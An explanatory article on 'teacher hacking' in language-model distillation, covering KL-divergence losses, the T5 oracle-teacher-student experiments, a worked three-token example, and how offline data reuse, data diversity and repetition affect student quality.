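# Teacher hacking in language model distillation

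## Distillation and the definition of teacher hacking

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and takes less computation to run. Teacher hacking is a failure of distillation in which the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the behaviour both models should have. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) named the failure in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* and measured it in language models, the kind of model used in chatbots.

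Distillation is widely used. Tiapkin and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples, and *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the newer open-weight models Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. A developer who distills a model can easily measure how closely the student matches the teacher, because the developer has both models. Where teacher hacking occurs, this measured match keeps improving after the student has started to get worse.

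### What distillation minimizes

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write a response, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the text. Write cᵢ for the context at step i, meaning the prompt x plus the first i − 1 tokens of the response, and π(v | cᵢ) for the probability that a model π gives to token v there. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, yₙ) is then a product:

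p(y | x) = π(y₁ | c₁) · π(y₂ | c₂) · … · π(yₙ | cₙ)

So a model amounts to a probability distribution over responses for every possible prompt, and that distribution is what the student has to copy.

The simplest way to copy it is to let the teacher write responses and train the student to predict them token by token. Researchers call this hard distillation. Soft distillation trains the student on the teacher's whole probability distribution at each step. After "The capital of Australia is", the hard version passes on only "Canberra", while the soft version also passes on how much probability the teacher gave to "Sydney" and to every other token. Tiapkin and colleagues study soft distillation, with a loss that averages a token-level penalty ℓ over the response:

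L(s) = E[ (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( s(· | cᵢ), t(· | cᵢ) ) ]

Here s is the student, t is the teacher, n is the length of the response, and E is the average over the prompts and responses in the training data. The penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the data source covers every response the teacher could write, the loss reaches zero only when the student equals the teacher.

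The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It has a direction. For a target t and a student s over the same vocabulary:

Forward: KL(t, s) = Σᵥ t(v) · log( t(v) / s(v) )

Reverse: KL(s, t) = Σᵥ s(v) · log( s(v) / t(v) )

Forward KL weights each token by the target's probability, so it grows large when the student assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the target. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for assigning high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the target. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the difference with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can have only one. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student's peak across both of the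 teacher's, while minimizing reverse KL places it near one of them. The survey also shows that the cross-entropy loss of classical distillation equals forward KL plus a constant, so minimizing either minimizes the other.

To compare whole responses, Tiapkin and colleagues add up the token-level divergences along text that the first-named model writes:

KLseq(π, π′) = E[ Σᵢ KL( π(· | cᵢ), π′(· | cᵢ) ) ], with y drawn from π

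Offline data are teacher responses that a developer generates once and reuses in every epoch, or pass through the training set. With online data, either the teacher or the student writes new responses for each training batch. Most of the literature calls training on online student data "on-policy distillation". In this case, the teacher supplies its probabilities at each point of the student's own text. Online student data are attractive because a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a small error ε on the expert's text compounds to a total error of order εT² over T steps. Online teacher data don't address this problem, because the contexts still come from the teacher. But both kinds of online data keep the student from seeing the same responses every epoch.

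### The teacher as a stand-in for the truth

Most developers who distill a model want good summaries, translations or answers, rather than a copy of the teacher for its own sake. Tiapkin and colleagues represent this goal as a true distribution ρ over responses, the one a human expert would produce. The teacher is an estimate of ρ. Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and distillation makes closeness to the teacher the target.

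The idea of an imperfect teacher is older than the term teacher hacking. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, built a theory around it for classification, where a model chooses among a fixed set of labels. Their ideal is a "Bayes teacher", which supplies the true probability of every label for an input x; call these probabilities b(x). They proved that training on b(x) gives an estimate of the true loss with no more variance than training on single observed labels, and usually with less. That is one explanation of why soft distillation works at all. A real teacher supplies some t(x) instead. Its architecture may be too simple to express b(x), and even a rich enough model learns from a finite sample by an imperfect optimization. If R is the student's true expected loss and R̃ the loss computed from the teacher's labels on N examples, then

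E[ (R̃ − R)² ] ≤ V/N + O( (E‖t(x) − b(x)‖)² )

where V is the variance of the teacher-weighted loss from one input to the next. More examples shrink V/N. They leave the other term alone, because it depends on the teacher's error.

A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to that error. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and distilled each into the same 8-layer student. Teacher accuracy rose with depth up to 56 layers, but beyond 14 layers the teachers' probability estimates got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. The researchers point out that the inequality is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that a worse teacher must make a worse student.

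Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do Not Blindly Imitate the Teacher* that a KL loss treats the teacher as perfect, and that the student inherits the teacher's biases. As a remedy, they expand the logarithm in the loss as a power series and change its leading coefficients from 1/m to 1/m + εₘ, which has the same effect as ordinary distillation from a corrected teacher. A search picks the changes that bring the corrected teacher closest to labelled validation data. They call the corrected model a "proxy teacher", whereas Tiapkin and colleagues use "proxy" for the flawed teacher itself.

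Experiments also suggest that a student that imitates its teacher more closely does not always perform better. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguished fidelity, how well a student matches its teacher's predictions, from generalization, how well it predicts unseen data. Students often matched their teachers poorly even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly, and when student and teacher shared an architecture, this mismatch was associated with better generalization. But when the teacher was a large ensemble of networks, higher fidelity improved generalization. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between teacher-student agreement and student performance.

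All of these comparisons are between finished students, so they don't show whether a single student that is already improving under a given teacher can get worse from further training. The theoretical work doesn't show this either, because it treats the teacher's error as a fixed penalty on the result. Tiapkin and colleagues remark that Zhang and colleagues did not examine the effect of over-optimizing the imitation objective. Tiapkin and colleagues raise that question and provide a way to measure the answer.

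### Definition 1

Let sₖ be the student's distribution over responses after k steps of training, t the teacher's, ρ the true one, and dist some measure of distance such as KL divergence. Training exhibits teacher hacking if, as k → ∞,

dist(sₖ, t) decreases while dist(sₖ, ρ) increases.

The student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving farther from the truth. Tiapkin and colleagues make a stronger claim in their informal description, that the student imitates the teacher "by exploiting imperfections in the teacher". Definition 1 does not specify a cause, so any process that produces these two trends qualifies, and the word "hacking" should not be read as implying that the student has intentions. The definition also relies on an infinite limit, but real training runs stop, so in practice researchers judge the two trends from a pair of curves. A larger difficulty is that nobody can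 compute ρ for ordinary text, so the experiments on small T5 models use a third model, the oracle, in its place.

A student that starts out closer to the truth than its teacher can satisfy the definition trivially, because imitation will tend to move it away from the truth. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) describes a deliberate case, with the weaker model R1-Distill-1.5B as teacher and the stronger JustRL-R1-1.5B as student. The student's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell toward the teacher's level. The pattern is the same, although a test score is not a distance between distributions. Developers rarely do this by accident. A more worrying case for them is a student that begins worse than its teacher, improves by imitating it, and then deteriorates while the imitation is still improving.

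Teacher hacking can look much like ordinary overfitting from the training loss alone, which keeps falling in both cases. An overfitted student has fitted the peculiarities of its training examples, so its distance to the teacher grows on held-out prompts, which it never trained on. A developer can detect this failure of imitation without access to ρ. In teacher hacking, the distance to the teacher keeps shrinking on held-out prompts, so the usual check for overfitting doesn't detect the problem.

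Inherited error is different from teacher hacking. A perfect copy of a flawed teacher has exactly the teacher's flaws, at distance dist(t, ρ) from the truth, yet every step of its training may have been an improvement. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, isolate this error in a mathematical model of small two-layer networks. The true function contains a hidden factor of strength δ that the teacher lacks. They prove that the course of training and the student's error against the teacher are exactly the same for every value of δ, while the student's error against the true function strictly increases with δ. In their model, then, measuring the distance to the teacher cannot reveal what the teacher misses. The proof compares tasks with different values of δ and does not require the student to get worse during training, whereas Definition 1 does.

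For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not, the student's distance from the truth can differ from the teacher's by at most the distance between student and teacher. As the student approaches the teacher, its error therefore approaches the teacher's. If the student's error falls to that level, the student has only inherited the teacher's error, but if it rises to that level, the student was once closer to the truth than its teacher and has lost that advantage.

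### A three-token example

Teacher hacking can occur with a vocabulary of just three tokens, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in some context the oracle gives the tokens probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the teacher gives them (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). The teacher ranks the tokens correctly but is overconfident, and it gives the third token a fifth of the probability it should. The student initially gives all three tokens nearly equal probabilities.

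| Stage of training | Student's probabilities | Forward KL from the teacher | Forward KL from the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.403 | 0.193 |
| Middle | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | 0.074 | 0.006 |
| Late | (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) | 0.001 | 0.094 |

The student's distance from the teacher falls throughout, while its distance from the oracle falls and then rises. Between the early and middle stages, moving toward the teacher also moves the student toward the oracle, because both give the first token a probability far above the student's early 0.34 and the third token one far below its early 0.33. By the middle stage, the student already gives the third token the oracle's probability of 0.10. Further imitation lowers it to 0.02, which moves the student away from the oracle.

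Most of the late rise comes from this rare token. Its term in the oracle's divergence is 0.10 · log(0.10 / s), where s is the student's probability for it. That term is zero at the middle stage and 0.10 · log 5 = 0.161 at the late one, which is more than the entire net rise. Meanwhile, the first token's term drops by 0.162 and the second's grows by 0.089. Because individual terms of a KL sum can be negative, each token's share of the rise is hard to read. A standard fix is to add the student's probability minus the oracle's to each term. These additions cancel across the vocabulary, and no term then falls below zero. With this correction, the rare token contributes 0.081, about nine tenths of the rise. Reverse KL weights the same mistake by the student's own small probability, so the mistake adds less to the total. The reverse KL distances from the oracle are 0.232, 0.006 and 0.062.

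The teacher's forward KL from the oracle is 0.089. The late student's is 0.094, and it would be 0.089 if the student matched the teacher exactly, so the student's final error can be correctly described as inherited. Definition 1 covers the period before that, when the student's forward KL from the oracle rose from 0.006, about one-fifteenth of the teacher's, to 0.094. Monitoring only the student's distance from the teacher would have given no reason to stop at the middle stage.

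The example has a single context and no dataset, so any data source that took the student along this path would produce the same late rise. Tiapkin and colleagues found the rise with offline data but not with online data, so the teacher's overconfidence alone cannot explain their result.

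## The experiment with an oracle, a teacher and a student

Tiapkin and colleagues used the oracle in place of the true distribution ρ. Because the oracle gives a probability for every token, they could measure how far a student was from it at any point in training. They adapted the design from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's 2023 study of reward models, which predict which responses people prefer.

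### Building the three models

The oracle is Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The teachers and students are T5-1.1 models from the same family, in small (77 million parameters), base (250 million) and large (800 million) sizes. All of them are encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network processes the prompt and another generates the response.

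Training has two stages. In the first, the oracle writes responses to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tune the future teacher and the future student on these responses. Both models already have some general language ability before this fine-tuning. The teacher becomes an imperfect copy of the oracle, because it is smaller and has learned from a limited sample, and the student becomes a rough copy too. In the second stage, the researchers distill the student from the teacher for 50 epochs and use the oracle only for measurement.

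The prompts come from three public datasets, while models write all the responses.

| Task | Dataset | Prompts for distillation | Oracle responses for fine-tuning | Maximum response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news articles | XSum | 200,000 | 25,000 or 100,000 | 128 tokens |
| Translating English to German | WMT-14 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 80 tokens |
| Following written instructions | Natural Instructions | 500,000 | 100,000 | 256 tokens |

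For XSum, the paper's main text gives 25,000 oracle responses, but its appendix gives 100,000. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which is right, because the number affects how good the teacher is. The appendix also lists a number of training steps that works out to 62.5 epochs instead of 50. Neither discrepancy should matter much for comparing data sources on the same task, where the students share a teacher.

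During distillation, the researchers tracked two distances on held-out prompts. The proxy metric, KLseq(t, s), is the student's distance from the teacher, and the golden metric, KLseq(o, s), is the student's distance from the oracle. Both are sums over a whole response, so their values are much larger than the training loss, which is a per-token average.

### The main run

In the main run, T5-large taught T5-base to summarize XSum articles, with forward KL as the loss. The offline dataset held one teacher response for each prompt. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on online data from either the teacher or the student.

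With offline data, the proxy metric (the student's distance from the teacher) kept falling, while the golden metric (its distance from the oracle) fell at first and then rose. A plot of the golden metric against the proxy metric is U-shaped. The rise appeared only after prolonged reuse of the data. Tiapkin and colleagues report that the golden metric stayed stable during the first one to three epochs.

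With online data, both metrics fell throughout, whether the teacher or the student generated the text. They reached about 7.1 (proxy) and 16.8 (golden), while the offline student never got below about 8.9 and 18.8. These figures are estimates from the plots. With natural logarithms, a proxy metric of 7.1 means that the teacher typically gives its own response about 1,200 times the probability that the student gives it. For the golden metric of 16.8, the ratio between oracle and student is about 20 million. These ratios multiply over all the tokens of a response, so the predictions at each step can still be fairly similar.

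The harm in this experiment came from reusing fixed data, not from closeness to the teacher in itself. The online students got closer to the teacher than the offline student ever did, and they also got closer to the oracle. All the students had the same loss and the same teacher, with the same flaws, but over 50 epochs the online students trained on about ten million responses, while the offline student trained repeatedly on the same 200,000. The teacher's flaws are still a precondition for the harm, because with a perfect teacher the two metrics would be identical.

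### Other tasks, losses and model sizes

The same pattern appeared in translation and instruction following. With online data both metrics fell, while with offline data the golden metric clearly rose and the proxy metric fell or levelled off. The lowest values that the students reached, again read from the axes, also agree with the main run:

| Task | Proxy metric, offline | Proxy metric, online teacher | Golden metric, offline | Golden metric, online teacher |
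|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 8.9 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| WMT-14 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| Natural Instructions | 1.9 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Fresh data brought the student closer to both the oracle and the teacher on every task. The advantage varied, and for translation the golden metric improved by only about 4 percent.

The researchers also tried reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two models with the average of both, in place of forward KL. In each case they changed the metrics to match the loss, and the offline student's golden metric still rose while its proxy metric fell.

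The reverse KL result shows that a difference between the texts used for the two metrics can't fully explain the main run. With forward KL, the proxy metric uses the teacher's text and the golden metric uses the oracle's. The offline student trains only on teacher text, so it might have kept improving on that kind of text while getting worse on the oracle's. With reverse KL, the student writes the text for both metrics, and the metrics still diverged.

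Teacher hacking did not appear with every pair of model sizes. When T5-base taught T5-small on offline XSum data, the proxy metric levelled off and the golden metric rose, which Tiapkin and colleagues count as teacher hacking. When T5-large taught T5-small, the golden metric rose again, but the proxy metric also rose slightly. The researchers classify this run as ordinary overfitting and suggest that the larger difference in size may explain it. T5-large has about ten times as many parameters as T5-small, while in the other two pairs the teacher was about three times the size of the student.

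### How different is this from overfitting?

Tiapkin and colleagues use the held-out proxy metric to tell teacher hacking from overfitting, which puts very similar runs into different categories. They count a flat proxy curve as teacher hacking and a slightly rising one as overfitting, although the golden metric gets worse in both cases. A flat curve also doesn't strictly satisfy Definition 1, which requires the distance to the teacher to decrease.

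Both failures appeared when the student saw the same responses many times, and neither appeared with online data. The same process may produce both. Each additional epoch on a fixed dataset teaches the student more about how the teacher behaves in general, but also fits the student more tightly to those particular responses. The general learning lowers the proxy metric much more than the golden metric. In the main run with online data, the proxy metric fell by more than 10, while the golden metric fell by at most 4.5. If fitting the particular responses raises both metrics by about the same amount, this increase will outweigh the improvement on the golden metric first. The golden metric then rises while the proxy metric is still falling. With a larger increase, the proxy metric would rise as well, as it did when T5-large taught T5-small.

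On this account, teacher hacking is overfitting that a held-out comparison with the teacher fails to reveal, and the student doesn't have to exploit any particular flaw. The published curves are consistent with this account but don't establish it. In a summary for lay readers, Tiapkin and colleagues write that a student trained repeatedly on the same examples "learns shortcuts instead of real language skills". They measured distances between distributions, which can show that a student has moved away from the oracle but can't identify a shortcut. They also trained without dropout, a common method of reducing overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Repeating the offline condition with dropout would be an easy way to test how much of the effect is overfitting.

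### Detecting the problem without an oracle

A developer with no oracle can't plot the golden metric. Tiapkin and colleagues propose watching the shape of the proxy curve instead. With online data, the proxy metric follows a power law in the amount of training k:

proxy(k) ≈ C · k^(−a), and therefore log proxy(k) ≈ log C − a · log k

Here C and a are constants. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −a. The ends of the online curves imply that a is roughly 0.18, so ten times as much training removes about a third of the remaining distance. The offline curve follows a similar line at first, then departs from it at about the time the golden metric begins to rise. A developer could fit a line to the early part of a run and treat a departure from it as a warning.

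The proposal sets no threshold for how large a departure has to be, and a curve can bend for harmless reasons. For example, a student too small to match its teacher will level off at some distance F above zero. Its curve looks like F + C · k^(−a), which also bends on a log-log plot, even if the student is not getting worse. A bend is a reason to test the student on the actual task, but it doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

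A straight line is even weaker evidence that all is well, as the work of Hara and Hino makes clear. In their model, what the teacher misses has no effect on the student's error against the teacher, and the training rule shows why. At each step the student receives a new random input ξ and changes the weights Jⱼ of its hidden unit j by

(η/N) · (t − s) · g′(xⱼ) · ξ

where t and s are the outputs of teacher and student, η is the learning rate, N is the number of input dimensions, xⱼ is the unit's weighted input and g′ is the slope of its activation function. The true function t₀ appears nowhere in this rule. If t₀ changes while the teacher stays the same, the student takes exactly the same steps and produces exactly the same curve. A detector that reads only this curve must give the same answer for a teacher that misses nothing and for one that misses a great deal. The reasoning also holds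 for large language models, as long as the teacher, the starting student and the training data stay the same.

Hara and Hino also work out how much the curve leaves out. If E(a, b) is half the mean squared difference between the outputs a and b, then

E(t₀, s) − E(t, s) = E(t₀, t) + mean[ (t₀ − t)(t − s) ]

When the student copies the teacher perfectly, t − s is zero and the last term disappears. The gap between the student's true error and its imitation error then equals the teacher's error. In the simulations, the gap reached about 0.27 when the true function was most complex and the missing factor was strongest. Imitation errors ranged from about 0.09 to 0.34. Enlarging the student barely changed the gap.

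This result is compatible with the detector, because the two concern different kinds of damage. Hara and Hino's student never sees the same input twice, so its training resembles the online condition, where Tiapkin and colleagues also found straight lines. A bend can reveal damage from reusing data, but not errors that the student inherits from its teacher. These errors can be large. In the main run, the online students followed the line to the end and were still about 16.8 from the oracle.

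In the runs with online data, a developer who chose a teacher for T5-small by the proxy metric alone would have picked the worse one. The student's distance from its teacher was about 9.9 with T5-base and about 11.9 with T5-large, but its distance from the oracle was about 22.7 with T5-base and about 21.7 with T5-large.

Larger models also have errors of this kind. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the scores that language model teachers gave to correct and incorrect reasoning for the same prompt. On some tasks, the teachers favoured the incorrect reasoning more than half the time, and doubling a teacher's size lowered this rate by only a few percentage points. A student could match such a teacher along a perfectly straight line. Hara and Hino conclude that developers need to assess the teacher separately from distillation, for example with external evaluations.

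### Limits of the experiment

The T5 models are far smaller than the language models that developers now distill, and most current chatbots, unlike T5, have only a decoder. The responses were also limited to 256 tokens, while current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A student that trains on its own text has more chances to drift into unusual contexts when its responses are longer. Yu and colleagues found a failure of this kind in 2026, in which repetitive student text made student and teacher agree more closely. The good results with online student data may therefore not carry over to long reasoning.

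The oracle is a convenient stand-in for human experts, but it belongs to the same model family as the teacher and the student. The teacher's errors come from its smaller size and from a limited sample of oracle responses. A real teacher may also have learned from systematically wrong data, and the experiment doesn't show how a student responds to such a teacher.

Tiapkin and colleagues judged the students by divergences and did not score their summaries or translations. With offline data on XSum, the golden metric rose by at most about 2 from its low of 18.8. That loss is measurable, but it's unclear whether a reader would notice it in the summaries. The plots of the golden metric also omit the teacher's own distance from the oracle, so they don't show whether the offline student was ever closer to the oracle than its teacher and then lost that advantage, or was behind the teacher all along.

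The February 2025 preprint shows smoothed curves without error bars and does not mention repeated runs. The version that Tiapkin and colleagues published at ICML, a machine learning conference, is also 18 pages long, and its abstract reports the same findings. The main pattern recurs across tasks and losses, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The exception with T5-large and T5-small is less certain, because classifying it as overfitting depends on a slight rise in one curve.

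## Changes to the training data that reduce the effect

Fully online data prevented teacher hacking in the T5 experiments, but using it for 50 epochs on XSum requires generating ten million new responses. Tiapkin and colleagues also tested changes to the data that take less computation. They kept the loss and the two models from the main run, so within each task only the data differed.

### Cheaper alternatives to fully online data

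Stopping training early takes the least compute of these changes because it skips most of the training. Offline data did no visible harm in the first one to three epochs. Early stopping doesn't replace new data, however, because the offline student never got as close to the oracle as the online students did. It's unclear whether the limit should count epochs or training steps. Three epochs on XSum amount to 600,000 training examples, which a developer with only 20,000 prompts would reach after 30 epochs.

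To test the effect of prompt variety, Tiapkin and colleagues held the number of responses at 200,000. They compared the ordinary offline dataset, which has one response for each of 200,000 prompts, with datasets that have two responses for each of 100,000 prompts and five for each of 40,000. The training loss and the proxy metric barely changed, but the golden metric was worse with fewer prompts. Instruction following showed the same pattern. Translation showed almost no effect, perhaps because the WMT-14 dataset consists of short sentences and had little variety to begin with.

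This result weakens the case for using the proxy curve as a warning, because nearly identical curves accompanied different amounts of damage. It is also evidence against the simplest overfitting explanation, that fitting particular responses raises both metrics by about the same amount. If that were right, using fewer prompts should also have worsened the proxy metric. The evidence is not decisive, though, because the result has no error bars.

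A developer who can't get more prompts can generate more responses to each one. Tiapkin and colleagues trained with two or three responses per prompt and the same number of training steps, so the student saw each response 25 or about 17 times instead of 50. Both metrics improved on XSum. On the other two tasks, the proxy metric improved only slightly, but the golden metric also improved, especially for translation, where the variety of prompts hardly mattered.

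The last option mixes offline and online data. At each training step, the student either received a batch from the fixed dataset or wrote a new one. With 10% student-written batches, the golden metric levelled off instead of rising. With 50%, the late rise disappeared, and with 90%, training looked almost the same as with student-written data alone. However, student-written text carries the risk of the repetition that Yu and colleagues found.

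### What each option costs

For XSum, the number of responses that each option requires over 50 epochs follows from the 200,000 prompts:

| Training data | Responses to generate | Times the student sees each stored response | Golden metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, one response per prompt | 200,000 | 50 | Falls, then rises |
| The same, stopped after 3 epochs | 200,000 | 3 | No late rise |
| Half the prompts, 2 responses each | 200,000 | 50 | Worse than ordinary offline |
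| A fifth of the prompts, 5 responses each | 200,000 | 50 | Worse than ordinary offline |
| All prompts, 2 responses each | 400,000 | 25 | Better than ordinary offline |
| All prompts, 3 responses each | 600,000 | about 17 | Better than ordinary offline |
| 10% student-written batches | 1.2 million | 45 | Levels off |
| 50% student-written batches | 5.2 million | 25 | No late rise |
| 90% student-written batches | 9.2 million | 5 | Nearly the same as fully online |
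| Fully online | 10 million | none stored | Falls throughout |

The mixtures include the 200,000 stored teacher responses. At up to 128 tokens per response, the totals range from 25.6 million tokens for ordinary offline data to 1.28 billion for fully online data.

The 10% mixture takes less compute to generate than its total of 1.2 million responses suggests, because the smaller student model writes a million of them. If compute is proportional to model size, those million responses take about as much as 310,000 from the teacher. The whole mixture then takes about as much compute as 510,000 teacher responses, between the amounts for the datasets with two and three responses per prompt. Tiapkin and colleagues did not compare these options directly, so it's unclear which gives the better student for the compute used. Stored responses have the practical advantage that a developer can generate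 them all before training starts.

Tiapkin and colleagues call data diversity the key factor in preventing teacher hacking. Their experiment with fewer prompts supports this for summarization and instruction following, because it kept the number of responses and repetitions the same. But they did not measure the diversity of any dataset, and their other changes added new text and reduced repetition at the same time. None of the experiments shows which of the teacher's errors the student picks up, or why varied data would protect the student from them.

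### More prompts or more text?

Later work on reasoning models casts doubt on the advice to prioritize prompts. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students on worked solutions that Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, generated for mathematics problems. They varied the number of problems from 500, with 128 attempted solutions each, to 16,000, with four each, and kept only the correct solutions. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks hardly changed for any of the four students they tested.

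The two results may be compatible. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained for three epochs by default, so a student with only 500 problems still saw many different solutions, each only a few times. The T5 students saw every response 50 times. A small set of prompts may do harm only when the student sees the same responses many times, although neither experiment tested this combination directly.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) found that, in distillation on student-written text, training on a single prompt recovered most of the improvement from a full dataset. The student writes new text at every step, so even one prompt leads to many different contexts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which describes the experiment, reports that the researchers grouped these contexts into clusters, and that text from one prompt had reached 65.9% of the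 clusters by step 100 and 71.5% by step 300.

Training on more correct teacher responses per prompt doesn't always help. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compared training students on one correct response per prompt (8,739 in total) with training them on all 57,380 correct responses. For four of the five students, scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 differed by at most 1.3 points. The fifth, Gemma-2-2B, scored 18.0% with one response per prompt and 23.2% with all of them.

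### When repetition helps

The strongest evidence against limiting epochs comes from Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions that often come from more capable models, and held the number of training updates fixed. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) after 128 epochs on 400 traces than after one epoch on 51,200. They used the learning rate that worked best for the single epoch, which should have favoured the larger dataset.

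The benefit of repetition had a limit, and smaller models reached it sooner. The table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks, with 51,200 updates in every run:

| Epochs | Different traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
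| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Qwen3-4B's accuracy declined after eight epochs but was still higher after 128 epochs than after one. Each result comes from a separate training run, so the decline doesn't show a single student getting worse as it trained. Runs with more epochs also used fewer traces, which may have contributed to the decline.

Olmo3-7B's loss on held-out traces rose substantially as it repeated its training data more often. This loss is forward KL plus a constant, so the student was moving away from the models it imitated while its benchmark scores improved, which is almost the reverse of teacher hacking.

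The results differ partly because a benchmark score and a distance between distributions measure different things. A benchmark checks only the final answer, which a student can reach in words its teacher would rarely have used. The training signal also differed, because Kopiczko and colleagues used hard distillation instead of soft.

Much of the improvement from repeating a smaller dataset came from learning to finish responses within the length limit. After one epoch on 51,200 traces, Olmo3-7B finished only 31% of its GPQA responses, and 13% of all its responses were correct. After 16 epochs on 3,200 traces, it finished 99%, and 40% of all its responses were correct. Among finished responses, accuracy was 43.0% after one epoch and 40.6% after 16. This comparison is imperfect because the one-epoch student may have finished mostly the easier questions. Still, repetition seems to have helped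 the student reach an answer more than it improved the answers. The T5 students wrote short summaries and translations, so they had much less to gain from learning to finish.

Whether additional data helped depended on the quality of the teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions from Qwen3 teachers with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and measured how many problems it solved in at least one of several attempts. As the number of updates grew from 6,400 to 25,600, the best pass rate rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with the larger teacher but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with the smaller one. Both of the smaller teacher's best results came from 32 epochs, on 200 traces at the lower number of updates and 800 at the higher, so the student saw more of the teacher's text but repeated each trace no more often. The evidence of harm is weak, because average accuracy with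 the smaller teacher fell only from 21.6% to 20.8% and the researchers used a single random seed.

Other results suggest that repetition and new data can both help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for the same number of updates on either 2,500 examples seen eight times or 20,000 seen once. The model trained on repeated examples scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, against 48.0% for the other. Training on all 20,000 examples eight times, in larger batches, raised the score to 66.0%. Clear overfitting appeared only when they combined 16 epochs with a doubled learning rate that never decreased.

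Training repeatedly on the same solutions can cause damage that doesn't show up in the score at the end of that training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another was trained on the same problems equally often, but with a different correct solution each time. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one more epoch of training on ordinary instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at about 95%. In a short stress test at three times the learning rate, the first copy scored 59.3% and the second 94.9%.

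Both copies trained on the same problems, so the repeated text caused the damage. The damage was also measurable before the later training, using a distance between distributions. The copy trained on repeated solutions gave each token of the original model's own solutions about 10% less probability on average, while the other copy had hardly changed. Five updates on new mathematics solutions were enough to restore almost all of the lost accuracy.

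In another experiment, Sheikh taught the model an efficient way to multiply numbers in base 7, a task it could rarely complete within the allowed length. Repeating a smaller set of solutions did worse from the start, with 37.9% correct against 66.3% for a copy that saw more solutions once each. The advantage of repetition that Kopiczko and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model already having most of the skill it needs.

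A fixed limit of one to three epochs is too strict for long reasoning traces, because it could stop training before the student has learned to finish an answer. Developers can instead choose the number of epochs by testing the student on the task it will perform, and test it again after any later training. The advice to generate new responses has better support. Sheikh found that generating a new solution each time the student returned to a problem prevented the damage in mathematics, without requiring more problems. However, neither new responses nor a limit on epochs corrects a poor teacher.

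### Students stronger than their teachers

An older result shows that a student can fit its teacher's errors even when it never sees the same example twice. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a model of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

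PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on the true labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its weak supervisor.

Students often exceeded their supervisors. But when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. On language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping according to the supervisor's labels recovered only about a third of that gain, so agreement with the supervisor was a poor guide to when to stop.

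Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that only fits the weak labels should copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Enough new data would therefore bring a strong student down to its supervisor's level. The T5 students were smaller than their teachers and had more to gain from imitation, which may be why new data helped them.

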